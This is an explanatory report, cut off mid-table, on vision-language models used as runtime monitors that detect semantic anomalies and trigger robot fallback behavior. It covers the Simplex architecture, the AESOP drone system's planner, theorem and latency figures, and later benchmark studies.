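# Vision-language models as runtime anomaly detectors that trigger robot fallback behavior

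## Why a robot would need a monitor that understands scenes

A runtime monitor watches a robot and its surroundings while the robot works, and can raise an alarm. Most monitors check quantities that instruments measure directly, such as the distance to an obstacle, the speed, or the confidence of a position estimate. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large models trained on text and images as monitors, usually vision-language models (VLMs), which can describe a picture or answer questions about it. They are used to detect situations that are strange or dangerous because of what they mean. After an alarm, the robot stops its task and switches to a fallback, which is a behavior that engineers prepared beforehand, such as slowing, hovering or landing elsewhere. The trigger is the rule that determines, from the monitor's output, when the robot switches.

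An air taxi is approaching a rooftop pad on a burning building. Its vision system has located the pad with high confidence, the planned path is clear of obstacles, and the aircraft has enough thrust to follow it. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) uses this case to separate two kinds of failure. A flight controller works with a state, a list of numbers such as position, orientation and velocity, and the fire changes none of them. Older monitors would not detect that the aircraft shouldn't land, because every check that engineers wrote in terms of the state still passes.

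A fire detector would catch a fire on the landing pad, but not ice, a crowd, or another aircraft. Sinha and colleagues concede that engineers can train a detector for each obstruction they think of, but argue that there will always be some class of failure nobody thought of. The case for a general model rests on this point. People can recognize a bad landing site they haven't seen before, and a model trained on a large share of what people have written and photographed might do the same.

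The burning roof is a semantic anomaly, a situation that is unusual because of what it means for the task, though each object in it may be familiar. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term with two incidents involving Tesla cars. In one, a car was following a truck that carried out-of-service traffic lights, and its display showed a stream of lights passing through the car before the driver assistance disengaged. In the other, a car braked for a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard. The object detectors correctly identified the traffic lights and the stop sign, but the systems did not account for how those objects related to their surroundings.

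Hazards, which are situations that can cause harm, only partly overlap with anomalies. An airliner on a known flight path may be a rare sight for an air taxi but need no response. A pedestrian stepping off the curb is a hazard but not an anomaly. Things that are harmless separately can also be hazardous together. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a walking robot that can safely pass a person or a ladder, but could make a person on a ladder fall by bumping into the ladder.

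Safety engineers use a broader term, out-of-distribution (OOD), for anything unlike the data on which a system was trained or has been shown to work. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) tie the term to the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which developers claim that a system is safe. Their example is a traffic-sign reader built for Europe that is shown a Chinese sign. The safety claims don't apply outside the domain, so a person or a system has to detect when the robot leaves it. Semantic anomalies can be hard to detect by comparing camera images with training images, because every part of the picture may resemble something in the training data.

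A monitor can miss a hazard, such as the burning roof, or raise a false alarm, meaning an alarm where no intervention was needed. It would raise a false alarm if it mistook steam from a rooftop vent for smoke and sent the aircraft away. A correct alarm can still come too late to be useful, so the lead time between the alarm and the harm it warns of also matters. How much harm a false alarm does depends on the fallback. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, observe that an emergency stop button solves the problem in a closed factory, whereas in a home or a café people and robots remain in close contact after the stop. An aircraft has no equivalent stop button, because its fallback has to take it somewhere.

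### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which pairs an untrusted controller with a safe substitute, long predates the use of language models on robots. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, defines it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

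Sha's example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* is about sorting, not robots. Sha supposes that a programmer has proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. The fast program may still run, under supervision. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, then checks that the list is in order. A timer limits how long it may take. If the fast program fails the check or runs out of time, the slow one does the sorting, so the result is always a sorted list.

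Controlling a machine is harder because nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct just by inspecting it, as they can with a sorted list. Sha judges the command by the state it would leave the machine in. The architecture has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a decision module between them. Each control cycle works as follows.

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
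2. The decision module works out which state the command would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the decision module lets the command through, even if the command looks odd.
4. If not, the decision module hands control to the simple controller before the command takes effect.

Many versions also switch back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which applies the scheme to a path-following robot, the decision module returns control once the system is safe and stable again. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor lets the pupil drive badly but intervenes while there is still room to brake. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated flight software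 should keep the aircraft in conditions that a second controller, based on the 747's older control laws, can handle. The University of Illinois course slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which are based on Sha's, label the simple subsystem "fallback", and the word has kept that meaning in robotics.

### Why the switch is classically a calculation

A machine can be obeying every safety rule at a moment when no controller could still keep it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the rule against hitting walls because it has not hit one yet, but no driver could keep it from crashing. The states from which a given controller can obey the rules forever are therefore a smaller set than the states that obey them now.

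A recovery set is a set of states in which a robot can remain indefinitely without violating its stated constraints, such as hovering inside an empty holding zone or standing on an alternative landing site. The fallback controller can still reach this set from a wider region around it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to decide when to switch to the fallback controller. Engineers take the region that this controller can handle and shrink it by the largest distance the state could move in one time step. The system switches as soon as the robot is outside the smaller region. This margin ensures that one more cycle under the untrusted controller cannot carry the robot to a state from which the fallback controller cannot recover.

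Reachability analysis computes such regions. Given a model of how the machine moves and what its motors can do, it finds every state the machine could reach within some time, or every state from which it can still avoid a forbidden area. Some designers compute the regions in advance. In one approach that *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes, the result is an ellipsoid, and the decision module only has to check whether the current state lies inside it. Others compute the reachable states while the vehicle drives and trigger the switch when those states touch an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that the trade-off between the two approaches is still unresolved. Computing regions during operation takes processing time, while regions fixed in advance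 are quick to check but so cautious that the robot loses performance.

This work gives engineers a safety guarantee that does not depend on the high-performance controller. Hobbs and colleagues stress that developers can replace that controller, or make it ten times more complex, without repeating the safety proof. They also describe how, in May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The system could do this from the aircraft's position and motion, without determining why the aircraft was diving.

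### What changes when a learned model judges the scene

Position and motion are not enough to identify the burning roof as unsafe. Reachability analysis can identify which states lead the air taxi to a forbidden area, but only if someone has marked the area as forbidden. Ganai and colleagues describe this limit of the classical tools, which require precise models of the environment and explicitly defined failure regions. In open surroundings, neither may exist. A VLM can judge that the roof is unsafe to land on, but its judgment is a learned model's answer to a question about a picture. Unlike the ellipsoid, it is not backed by a calculation.

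Putting such a model in the decision module reverses Sha's scheme, which reserved that position for something small enough to verify. A VLM is among the most complex software on the robot. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* states that the scheme's guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module both execute correctly in every control cycle. A large model can fail to meet this condition because it sometimes gives wrong answers and may need many cycles to give any answer.

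In Simplex, a single calculation determines both whether there is danger and whether the fallback can still work, so the decision module can wait until the last safe moment. With a semantic monitor, the VLM judges whether the robot should abandon its task, while the older mathematics can still establish whether it is able to. Sinha and colleagues divide the problem this way. They assume a list of recovery sets prepared in advance, such as an alternate landing zone, and use a language model only to choose whether to head for one of them and which. The design has to budget for the model's delay, because even a correct choice is useless if the aircraft can no longer reach the alternate zone.

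Designers can also keep the decision module simple and widen what it checks. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) wraps a driving model in what it calls a semantic safety envelope. The driving model is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a controller built on a VLM that turns images and an instruction into motor commands. The envelope is a short rule that compares the direction of the predicted path with the active navigation command, and also accounts for speed and junctions. If the command is to turn left and the path bends right, the system switches to the fallback. This rule is fast and easy to read, but it would allow a commanded left turn into a burning street. The fallback in that experiment was a planner inside the CARLA driving simulator with a detailed map and the true position of every other road user, which is more information than any real car's fallback has.

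### What a vision-language model takes in and returns

A VLM takes one or more images and a text prompt, which might describe the robot's task and ask whether anything in the images makes the task unsafe. The model converts both into long lists of numbers. An engineer can get an answer from these numbers in two ways, and few choices matter more for a moving robot.

The familiar way is to let the model generate its answer as text, one word fragment at a time. Each fragment requires another pass through the network, so longer answers take more time. But the text can describe what is wrong, whether it is dangerous and which fallback would suit. This report calls the answer a verdict. A verdict concerns one observation and is valid for the moment when the camera took it.

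The other way is to stop early and use the embedding, a vector that summarizes the input. Inputs with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. Sinha and colleagues store the embeddings of many ordinary observations from earlier runs, then measure how far the current observation's embedding lies from its nearest neighbors in the store. The observation counts as an anomaly if that distance is greater than it was for 95 percent of the ordinary observations. This method needs only a single pass and no generated words, but it produces only a measure of unfamiliarity, without explaining the anomaly or indicating whether it is dangerous. The threshold also causes false alarms on about one in twenty ordinary observations.

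Sinha and colleagues timed both methods with models available in 2024, using a small onboard computer of the kind that drones carry. A compact embedding model took 0.028 seconds on average. GPT-4, queried over the network and asked to reason step by step before answering, took 18.9 seconds. A drone flying at 2.5 meters per second travels 7 centimeters in 0.028 seconds and about 47 meters in 18.9 seconds. Both models worked on text that an object detector produced from the camera image, which took another 0.025 seconds. Newer models and shorter answers have changed these figures, but generating a sentence still takes more passes through a model than computing one embedding.

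### The first statement of the idea, in 2023

Elhafsi and colleagues were the first to propose a language model as a monitor for semantic anomalies. Their experiments are now dated because the model they used, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, could not process images. Instead, an object detector turned the camera view into short phrases, such as "a cyclist on the sidewalk", twice a second. A prompt gave the model these phrases, told it that it was the fault monitor of an autonomous vehicle, and posed four questions about each object, including whether the object is common on the road and whether the car can drive safely in its presence.

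They rebuilt the two Tesla incidents in the CARLA simulator and added scenes with out-of-place objects, such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. The monitor detected 92 percent of 50 anomalies. Two conventional OOD detectors, with thresholds set to give false alarms on 5 percent of the ordinary driving scenes, detected 30 and 48 percent. The conventional detectors were better at detecting mistakes by the car's own object detector. One of them detected 80 percent of these mistakes and the language model detected 9 percent, so neither type could replace the other.

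The 92 percent figure counts an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any time while it was in view, so it doesn't measure how early the warnings came. The study counted false alarms per observation, and the rate was 22 percent. At two observations per second, that is a false alarm every two or three seconds on average, too often for a car to pull over each time. Much of the error came from the object detector's descriptions. When Elhafsi and colleagues replaced them with correct descriptions from the simulator, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies and false alarms fell to 8 percent.

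In one recorded error, the model raised a false alarm over "a building by the road" because the building might block the view. In another, it failed to flag a stop sign on a billboard because "the vehicle should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". Both verdicts flipped when the experimenters listed the same objects in a different order.

A second experiment bears on whether such alarms predict failure. A simulated robot arm under a learned policy had to put colored blocks into bowls, with an extra object on the table that sometimes resembled a block or bowl. The model flagged 86 percent of the lookalikes and 16 percent of the other objects, close to what people would flag. But the arm often failed for no visible reason, about 30 percent of the time even with no extra object on the table. Adding up the published counts for the 500 episodes with an extra object gives a failure rate of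 51 percent after an alarm and 49 percent without one, so the alarms were almost useless for predicting failure in this setting.

Elhafsi and colleagues did not study recovery. They suggested that later monitors should process images directly and account for what the robot can and cannot do.

### Four questions for every case

In the driving experiment, false alarms fell by more than half when the same model, with the same prompt, received better input. That input does not have to come from a camera. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) sorts monitors for VLA policies into those that read images, those that read the policy's internal activations and those that read its predicted actions. An image may reveal a danger, such as a burning roof, that the predicted actions do not show, while the actions may reveal a hesitating arm when the image looks normal.

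*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that time spent on diagnosis may allow the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. The whole interval from the camera exposure to the first changed motor command therefore has to fit within the lead time.

While the robot waits for the monitor's verdict, it can carry on, slow down, stop, or steer so that several fallbacks stay within reach. It carries on by default, but an aircraft on final approach that does so may lose the fallbacks the verdict is supposed to choose between.

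If the VLM can only request a fallback, and a classical decision module still enforces the physical limits, then a missed anomaly leaves the robot about as safe as it was without the VLM, unless someone has let it fly faster or closer to people because it has a monitor. A false alarm only loses a delivery or causes a delay if the fallback is harmless where the robot is. That depends on the scene too, because a proof that a drone can reach a field and land in it doesn't show that the field is free of people.

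## AESOP: a drone that keeps its landing options open while a language model decides

AESOP is a monitoring and control system for robots that Sinha and colleagues presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Delft in July 2024. A fast detector that takes little compute runs at every control step. The system calls a slow reasoner, a generative language model, only after the detector raises an alarm. The name refers to the author of "The Tortoise and the Hare". While the slow reasoner works, the robot keeps moving, but only along paths from which it can still reach every landing site the reasoner might choose. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its accuracy figures are out of date. The controller is less dated because it depends on how long an answer takes, not on which model gives it.

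### The predecessor: a single fallback that starts at once

AESOP's planner extends one from *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023), which addresses robots whose camera-based position estimate suddenly fails. In the paper's simulation of an aircraft taxiing down a runway, a neural network trained on images of clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position. Rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

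In model predictive control (MPC), a computer plans the robot's movements over the next few seconds, carries out only the first command, and plans again at the next time step. Fallback-Safe MPC computes two plans at each step, one for the task and one that ends in a recovery set, and makes both begin with the same command. If the monitor raises an alarm one step later, the robot has already taken the first step of a workable fallback and continues with it.

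In a second simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road with safe landing areas on both sides. The planner kept the near side within reach, slowed down, and switched to the far side once it had found a complete path across. When a different planner looked for a fallback only after the fault, the drone crashed in the forbidden strip between the two sides.

This design leaves no time for deliberation, because the fallback starts as soon as the monitor's one number crosses a threshold. If a language model needs seconds to choose among several fallbacks, the robot keeps moving in the meantime, and some of the fallbacks may become unreachable. AESOP extends the shared beginning of the plans from one command so that it covers all the time the language model may need.

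### The fast detector

The fast detector works with embeddings of short texts. For an air taxi, Sinha and colleagues wrote a text that describes the reader as the runtime monitor of a passenger aircraft, gives the current task and lists the objects in view. They found that embedding only an object's name did not work, because it left out how the object related to the task. For example, a drone is ordinary on the ground but is a reason to land elsewhere if it is on the landing pad.

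During operation, the system computes the embedding $e_t$ of the current description and compares it with the embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_N$ in its store of ordinary observations. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The anomaly score is the highest similarity found, with its sign reversed:

$$s(e_t) = -\max_{i}\ \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

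A score close to −1 means that the store contains something nearly identical. The threshold $\tau$ comes from the scores of the ordinary observations themselves:

$$\tau = \inf\left\{\, q : \frac{\left|\{\, i : s_{-i}(e_i) \le q \,\}\right|}{N} \ge \alpha \right\}$$

Here $s_{-i}(e_i)$ is the score of stored observation $i$ against the rest of the store, and $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary observations that should pass. The system leaves out observation $i$ because it would match itself perfectly. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, $\tau$ is the smallest value for which at least 95 percent of the ordinary scores are at or below it. The detector raises an alarm when $s(e_t)$ exceeds $\tau$. In most of their tests, Sinha and colleagues scored each observation against the five nearest stored observations, which worked better than using only the nearest when the store was small.

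This threshold limits false alarms on observations that resemble the store, but it doesn't limit misses. The 2023 work limited misses instead, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. If engineers have recordings of $n$ perception faults and choose a risk level $\delta$, the probability that the monitor misses a new fault is at most $\delta + 1/(n+1)$, plus a term for any difference between the recordings and the real deployment. To get the total down to 5 percent without an alarm at every step, they need at least 20 recorded faults. Engineers can feasibly record that many for rain on a runway, but they have no recordings of a semantic anomaly that nobody has thought of, so AESOP does not provide this bound.

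### The slow reasoner

After an alarm, the system sends a generative model the scene description and the list of available fallbacks. The model returns 0 if the robot can continue its task, or a number from 1 to $d$ to send the robot to one of the $d$ prepared recovery sets. A fixed answer format keeps the reply length fairly stable, which also keeps the delay fairly stable.

The fast detector flags unfamiliar scenes, and the slow reasoner then assesses whether they are dangerous. In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector because no keyboard had appeared in the earlier flights. The slow reasoner classified it as harmless, and the drone landed as planned.

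Both stages worked from the output of OWL-ViT, an object detector that searches an image for things described in free text. In this system, it returned phrases such as "on the red box". If OWL-ViT missed an object, neither the fast detector nor the slow reasoner had any information about it.

### Several plans with a common beginning

At every control step, the planner computes one nominal trajectory, which pursues the task, and one recovery trajectory for each recovery set on its current list $\mathcal{Y}$. All of them must respect the robot's motion model and its stated limits, such as maximum speed. Each recovery trajectory must end in its own recovery set within a planning horizon of $T$ steps. The planner then looks for the nominal trajectory that makes the best progress, subject to two constraints that tie the plans together:

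$$u^i_{t} = u^0_{t} \quad \text{for all } i \in \mathcal{Y}$$

$$u^i_{t:t+K} = u^j_{t:t+K} \quad \text{for all } i, j \in \mathcal{Y}$$

Here, $u^i_t$ is the command at time $t$ in trajectory $i$, and trajectory 0 is the nominal one. The first constraint makes the next command the same in every trajectory. The second makes the recovery trajectories identical for $K$ steps, the longest the slow reasoner may take, so they diverge only after its verdict is due. $K$ must be less than $T$. The nominal trajectory shares only its first command with the recovery trajectories, so the drone can fly fairly normally as long as nothing is wrong.

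Without the second constraint, the plans for landing on the left and on the right could diverge immediately. After following the left plan for a second or two, the drone might no longer be able to land on the right.

### One alarm in time order

In one simulation, a drone flies toward a landing site but can divert to a parking lot or an open field. The planner uses 0.1-second steps, plans 4 seconds ahead and allows 1.5 seconds for the slow reasoner, so $T$ is 40 steps and $K$ is 15.

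1. Up to 2.5 seconds into the flight, every score stays below the threshold. The drone heads for its destination, and the planner checks at each step that recovery trajectories exist.
2. At 2.5 seconds, an observation scores above the threshold. The system records the time, fixes the list of recovery sets that are reachable at that moment, and sends the description and the list to the slow reasoner.
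3. While it waits, the planner keeps solving the same problem for the same list. It shortens both the planning horizon and the shared trunk by one step each time. The drone descends and slows down.
4. The verdict arrives by 4.0 seconds. If it is "continue", normal planning resumes. If it names a recovery set, the planner drops the other trajectories and follows that one.
5. By 6.6 seconds, which is $T+1$ steps after the alarm, the drone is inside the chosen recovery set.

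The drone slows down in the third step because the constraints require that it still be able to reach both sites 1.5 seconds later, and flying slower makes that possible. There is no separate rule for slowing down. The drone's average speed over the whole flight was about 2.5 meters per second.

The algorithm does not use the fast detector between the alarm and the verdict, or while the drone flies to a recovery set. The verdict is based on the scene at 2.5 seconds, so a truck that enters the parking lot at 3 seconds does not affect it. After a "continue" verdict, the detector is active again, and a harmless object still in view can set off a second alarm. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn from the slow reasoner's dismissals.

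### What Theorem 1 promises

The theorem begins from one supposition, that at the start of the flight the planning problem has a solution for at least one recovery set. It then makes three promises about a robot that follows the algorithm:

- The robot respects its stated limits on state and commands at all times.
- At every moment, at least one recovery set remains available.
- If the slow reasoner chooses recovery set $y$ after an alarm at time $t_{\text{anom}}$, the robot is inside that set at every step from $t_{\text{anom}} + T + 1$ onward.

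The proof constructs each new plan from the previous one. If the planner has a valid recovery trajectory now, the rest of that trajectory is still valid after one step, but it is one step too short for the new planning horizon. Because the robot can remain in a recovery set indefinitely, the planner can always complete the plan by adding a step there. After an alarm, the horizon shrinks along with the plan, so no extra step is needed. If the verdict arrives within $K$ steps, the robot is still on the initial segment shared by all the planned trajectories and can follow any of them.

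The same argument explains why the theorem guarantees only one available recovery set before an alarm. After two recovery trajectories move forward by one step, they share one step fewer than the planner requires, and it may be impossible to restore that step for both. A single trajectory always remains feasible because it doesn't have to share steps with another. In their simulations, Sinha and colleagues had the planner look for combinations of at least two sets, and they report that several simple fallbacks stayed available in practice. But the theorem would still hold if the drone had only one option left, even if it was the wrong one.

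The theorem holds whether or not the slow reasoner's verdict is correct. If the reasoner sends the drone to a field full of people, the theorem still guarantees that the drone will get there. If the reasoner answers "continue" above a burning roof, the drone lands on the roof without violating any stated limit.

The guarantee about limits is also narrower than it may seem, because a semantic anomaly is by definition something that the list of limits leaves out. During the wait, the planner avoids only the obstacles it has been given, so it won't avoid the flock of birds that caused the alarm unless someone has entered the birds as an obstacle. The method suits a hazard that stays at the destination, such as a fire on the landing pad, much better than one that crosses the flight path within the next second. The theorem doesn't help if the fast detector misses the anomaly, because the slow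 reasoner then never runs.

### The conditions on a real drone

AESOP's theorem assumes that the robot knows its own state and moves exactly as its dynamics model predicts. The 2023 planner, by contrast, computed every position that the drone might reach under bounded wind and bounded estimation error, and kept all of them within the limits.

In the laboratory, the real drone's planner used a simple model that omitted ground effect, the extra lift that a rotor produces close to a surface. When the drone tried to land on its alternative site, ground effect pushed it upward. The external cameras that tracked its position also had a blind spot there, and the drone made a small jump before it landed. The drone was not damaged, but strictly speaking, the theorem no longer applied to the flight.

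The deadline $K$ is the harder condition to meet. The simulations used 1.5 seconds, a figure from another group's measurements of short, chat-style exchanges with GPT-4. The real drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo over the network, with instructions to reason step by step, and the average answer took 3.10 seconds, about twice as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore sent the model 500 queries with the prompt from the experiment and recorded the delays. They set $K$ to 4.3 seconds, the time within which 95 percent of the answers arrived.

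So $K$ is an observed percentile, not an upper bound. About 25 of the 500 test answers took longer than $K$, which suggests that roughly one alarm in twenty would break the theorem's condition, and more on a poor connection. No answer came late during the flights, but those flights involved few alarms. The algorithm has no rule for a late answer, and Sinha and colleagues list this as an open problem. One remedy would be a default recovery set that takes effect at the deadline. The proof works for any recovery set on the list, so the drone would still reach one within its limits, though perhaps not the best one.

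A longer deadline means slower flight. With $K$ at 4.3 seconds, the planner planned 10 seconds ahead and kept the drone below 1 meter per second.

| Component on the drone's onboard computer or over the network | Average time |
|---|---|
| Planner, one solution | 0.023 s |
| OWL-ViT object detector | 0.025 s |
| MPNet embedding (110 million parameters) | 0.028 s |
| Mistral embedding (7 billion parameters) | 0.32 s |
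| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step-by-step answer | 3.10 s |
| GPT-4, step-by-step answer | 18.88 s |

The first three components together take less than a tenth of a second, so the fast loop can run about ten times per second. GPT-4's average answer took almost twice as long as the real drone's planning horizon, which has to be longer than $K$.

### Simulated and real flights

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights to measure the effect of the longer trunk. In each, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment between 1 and 4 seconds, and the slow reasoner then picked one of four landing regions. AESOP reached the chosen region in all 500 flights. The old fallback-safe planner reached it in 23 percent, and a naive planner that began looking for a path only after the reasoner had picked a region did so in 15 percent.

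Both baselines failed because they could no longer reach the chosen landing area once the language model had decided, as Sinha and colleagues also explain on their project page. In one example, the alarm came at 3 seconds and the model's verdict sent the drone to a grassy area that it was just passing. The naive planner had flown on for 1.5 seconds and could not turn back in time. The fallback-safe planner always had valid recovery plans, but during the wait it had replaced the grassy areas in those plans with a rooftop and a parking lot farther along. Both crashed outside the landing regions, while AESOP had kept the grass within reach.

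The 100 percent figure confirms that the implementation matches the theorem when the language model answers by the deadline. It doesn't measure the model's judgment, since a flight counted as a success if the drone reached whichever region the model had named. The anomalies existed only as text, so the drone could not collide with one while it waited. The 23 percent figure is also a little unfair to the older design, which was built to start the fallback at the moment of the alarm but here had to keep flying its task until a language model answered.

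The laboratory flights used a red box as the landing site, with a blue box and a holding zone in the air as fallbacks. Sinha and colleagues describe four cases:

- With only ordinary clutter on the floor, such as a bicycle tire and a soccer ball, the drone landed on the red box.
- With another drone on the red box, it pulled back and diverted to the blue one.
- With drones on both boxes, it pulled back in the same way and then went to the holding zone.
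- With the unfamiliar keyboard on the floor, it slowed down, waited for the verdict and then landed on the red box.

The study gives no success rate for these demonstrations. To set the threshold, Sinha and colleagues flew over the area again with unfamiliar objects and blocked landing boxes, then chose a value at which the detector caught at least 90 percent of those anomalies. Unlike the formula above, this procedure required examples of the kind of anomaly they wanted to detect.

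### How well the 2024 models judged

The largest test of the fast detector was text-only and used 18,400 descriptions of scenes that an air taxi might meet, each with up to three objects. With MPNet, a small model trained to produce embeddings, the detector correctly classified 93 percent as ordinary or anomalous. GPT-4 reached 75 percent when it had to answer at once and 86 percent when it reasoned step by step. The comparison favors the detector, because GPT-4 had no access to the detector's store of ordinary scenes. Sinha and colleagues argued that the store was too large for the context windows of the time, which limit how much text a model can take in at once.

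The store in this test contained nearly every kind of object that counted as ordinary, and accuracy fell steadily as Sinha and colleagues removed kinds from it. The distinctions could be subtle. For example, a flying bird was ordinary but a swarming flock was an anomaly.

The test of the slow reasoner used dangerous and harmless anomalies from the same collection, and the language model had to choose whether the aircraft should continue or fall back. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose the fallback for 89 percent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, it chose the fallback for only 65 percent of the dangerous ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo with step-by-step reasoning chose the fallback for 82 percent of the dangerous anomalies and 28 percent of the harmless ones.

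The drone flights used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which chose to fall back for more than a quarter of the harmless anomalies in this test. GPT-4 did clearly better but took six times as long, and it was not used in the flights. The test scored only whether the model chose to fall back, not which fallback it picked, and Sinha and colleagues say that the correctness of that choice needs further study.

### The driving scenes and the store of normal data

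Sinha and colleagues also tested detectors on images that Elhafsi and colleagues made in the CARLA driving simulator, with stop signs on billboards and traffic lights on trucks. This was the only test in the study where some models worked directly from images. Those models included GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions.

| Detector | Input | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
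|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet embeddings | corrected list of objects | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral embeddings | corrected list of objects | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings | image | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, immediate answer | image | 97% | 27% |
| GPT-4V, step-by-step answer | image | 89% | 10% |

In the first two rows, "corrected" means that Sinha and colleagues replaced OWL-ViT's mistakes with the true objects, which nobody can do on a real road. OWL-ViT often misread the simulator's artificial images, for example by labeling an ordinary stop sign as a picture of a stop sign. With OWL-ViT's uncorrected descriptions, the Mistral detector's accuracy dropped from 94 to 70 percent.

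Speed is a problem here too, because Mistral takes 0.32 seconds to compute an embedding on the drone's computer, longer than six of the 0.05-second steps in the laboratory flights. MPNet is fast enough, but it missed almost a third of the anomalies and was less accurate in scenes with more objects.

CLIP needs no list of objects, so it seemed to avoid both difficulties, but it raised many false alarms on unfamiliar routes. In the comparison above, the store held ordinary images from the same routes on which the anomalies later appeared. When Sinha and colleagues rebuilt the store using only routes that never passed an anomaly, CLIP's false alarm rate rose from 5 to 57 percent. Its embeddings reflect how a place looks as well as what is in it, so a new street with nothing wrong in it could count as an anomaly.

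Sinha and colleagues report that false alarms with Mistral rose from 5 to 19 percent in the same test, although they write that differences in visual appearance do not affect the text-based detectors. New routes may bring new combinations of objects as well as new scenery, and in either case the 5 percent in the threshold formula applies only to places that resemble those in the store. The slow reasoner can dismiss some of the extra alarms, but each one still slows the robot and requires a query, and at ten checks per second they add up quickly.

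### Later tests and successors

Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, returned to the CARLA scenes with image embeddings from DINOv2, a newer vision model. They kept AESOP's store, similarity score and quantile threshold but divided each image into 256 patches so the detector could also locate the anomaly. To set the threshold, they compared each image only with images from other drives, because consecutive frames look almost the same and comparing them would have made ordinary driving seem more uniform than it is.

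The results were much weaker than in 2024, although the material was largely the same. The patch method detected 36 percent of the anomalous frames, with false alarms on 49 percent of the ordinary ones. A version that compared whole objects and ignored small isolated regions detected 44 percent, with 17 percent false alarms. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o detected 33 percent, with 3 percent false alarms. It did well on an elephant or a robot in the road but caught only 12 percent of the stop signs on billboards. Ronecker and colleagues suspect that the few examples in its prompt did not make clear what a semantic anomaly is. The two studies also differ in their models, prompts and mix of scenes, so the gap has no single explanation.

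In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) used AESOP's fast detector as a baseline on 240 runs of a real robotic crane. The anomalies were weakened motors and knocks to the load. Beddow and colleagues scored each detector by average precision, which summarizes how well its alarms match the anomalies across all thresholds; a perfect score is 1. AESOP's detector scored 0.47 when a motion-capture system tracked the crane and 0.24 when ordinary cameras did. Random alarms scored 0.17. Beddow and colleagues' own learned model of the crane's motion scored 0.93 with motion capture and 0.77 with cameras.

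AESOP was not built for such faults. To use it, Beddow and colleagues had to translate joint speeds into phrases such as "slewing left slowly", which discards most of the information about a weakening motor. Even so, the result shows that a robot with a semantic monitor still needs a separate check on its mechanics.

Both of these studies tested only the fast detector, not the planner. Later systems combine the parts differently. Hodge and colleagues group AESOP with FORTRESS (Ganai and colleagues, 2025) because both use large pretrained models to find a fallback during operation. AESOP selects from a prepared list, whereas FORTRESS plans new fallback paths. FORTRESS has its models identify fallback goals and possible dangers during normal operation, so most of the slow reasoning is done before an alarm. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) has a VLM compare candidate paths with a delay of 1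 to 2 seconds, and gives each answer less weight as it ages.

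## What the model is shown and asked: tests on recorded robot runs

AESOP's language model received a list of objects and returned a number. With a VLM, engineers can supply one image or a series, with or without measurements from other sensors, and ask for a yes or no, a danger level or a step-by-step analysis. Recordings of past robot runs are convenient for comparing these options because every version of the monitor receives the same events.

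*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 versions on 25 recorded runs. The models judged the images offline, after the robots had finished driving, so no verdict made a robot slow down or stop.

### Recordings, labels and prompt

The recordings contain 34,912 labeled images. Fifteen runs come from HuRoN, a collection in which a robot drives indoors among people. Three come from a TIAGo, an indoor robot made by PAL Robotics, and seven from CrowdBot, in which a robot drives through outdoor crowds. Farooq and colleagues derived the labels from sensor data, mainly from distances:

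| Recordings | Images | Unsafe | Potentially unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
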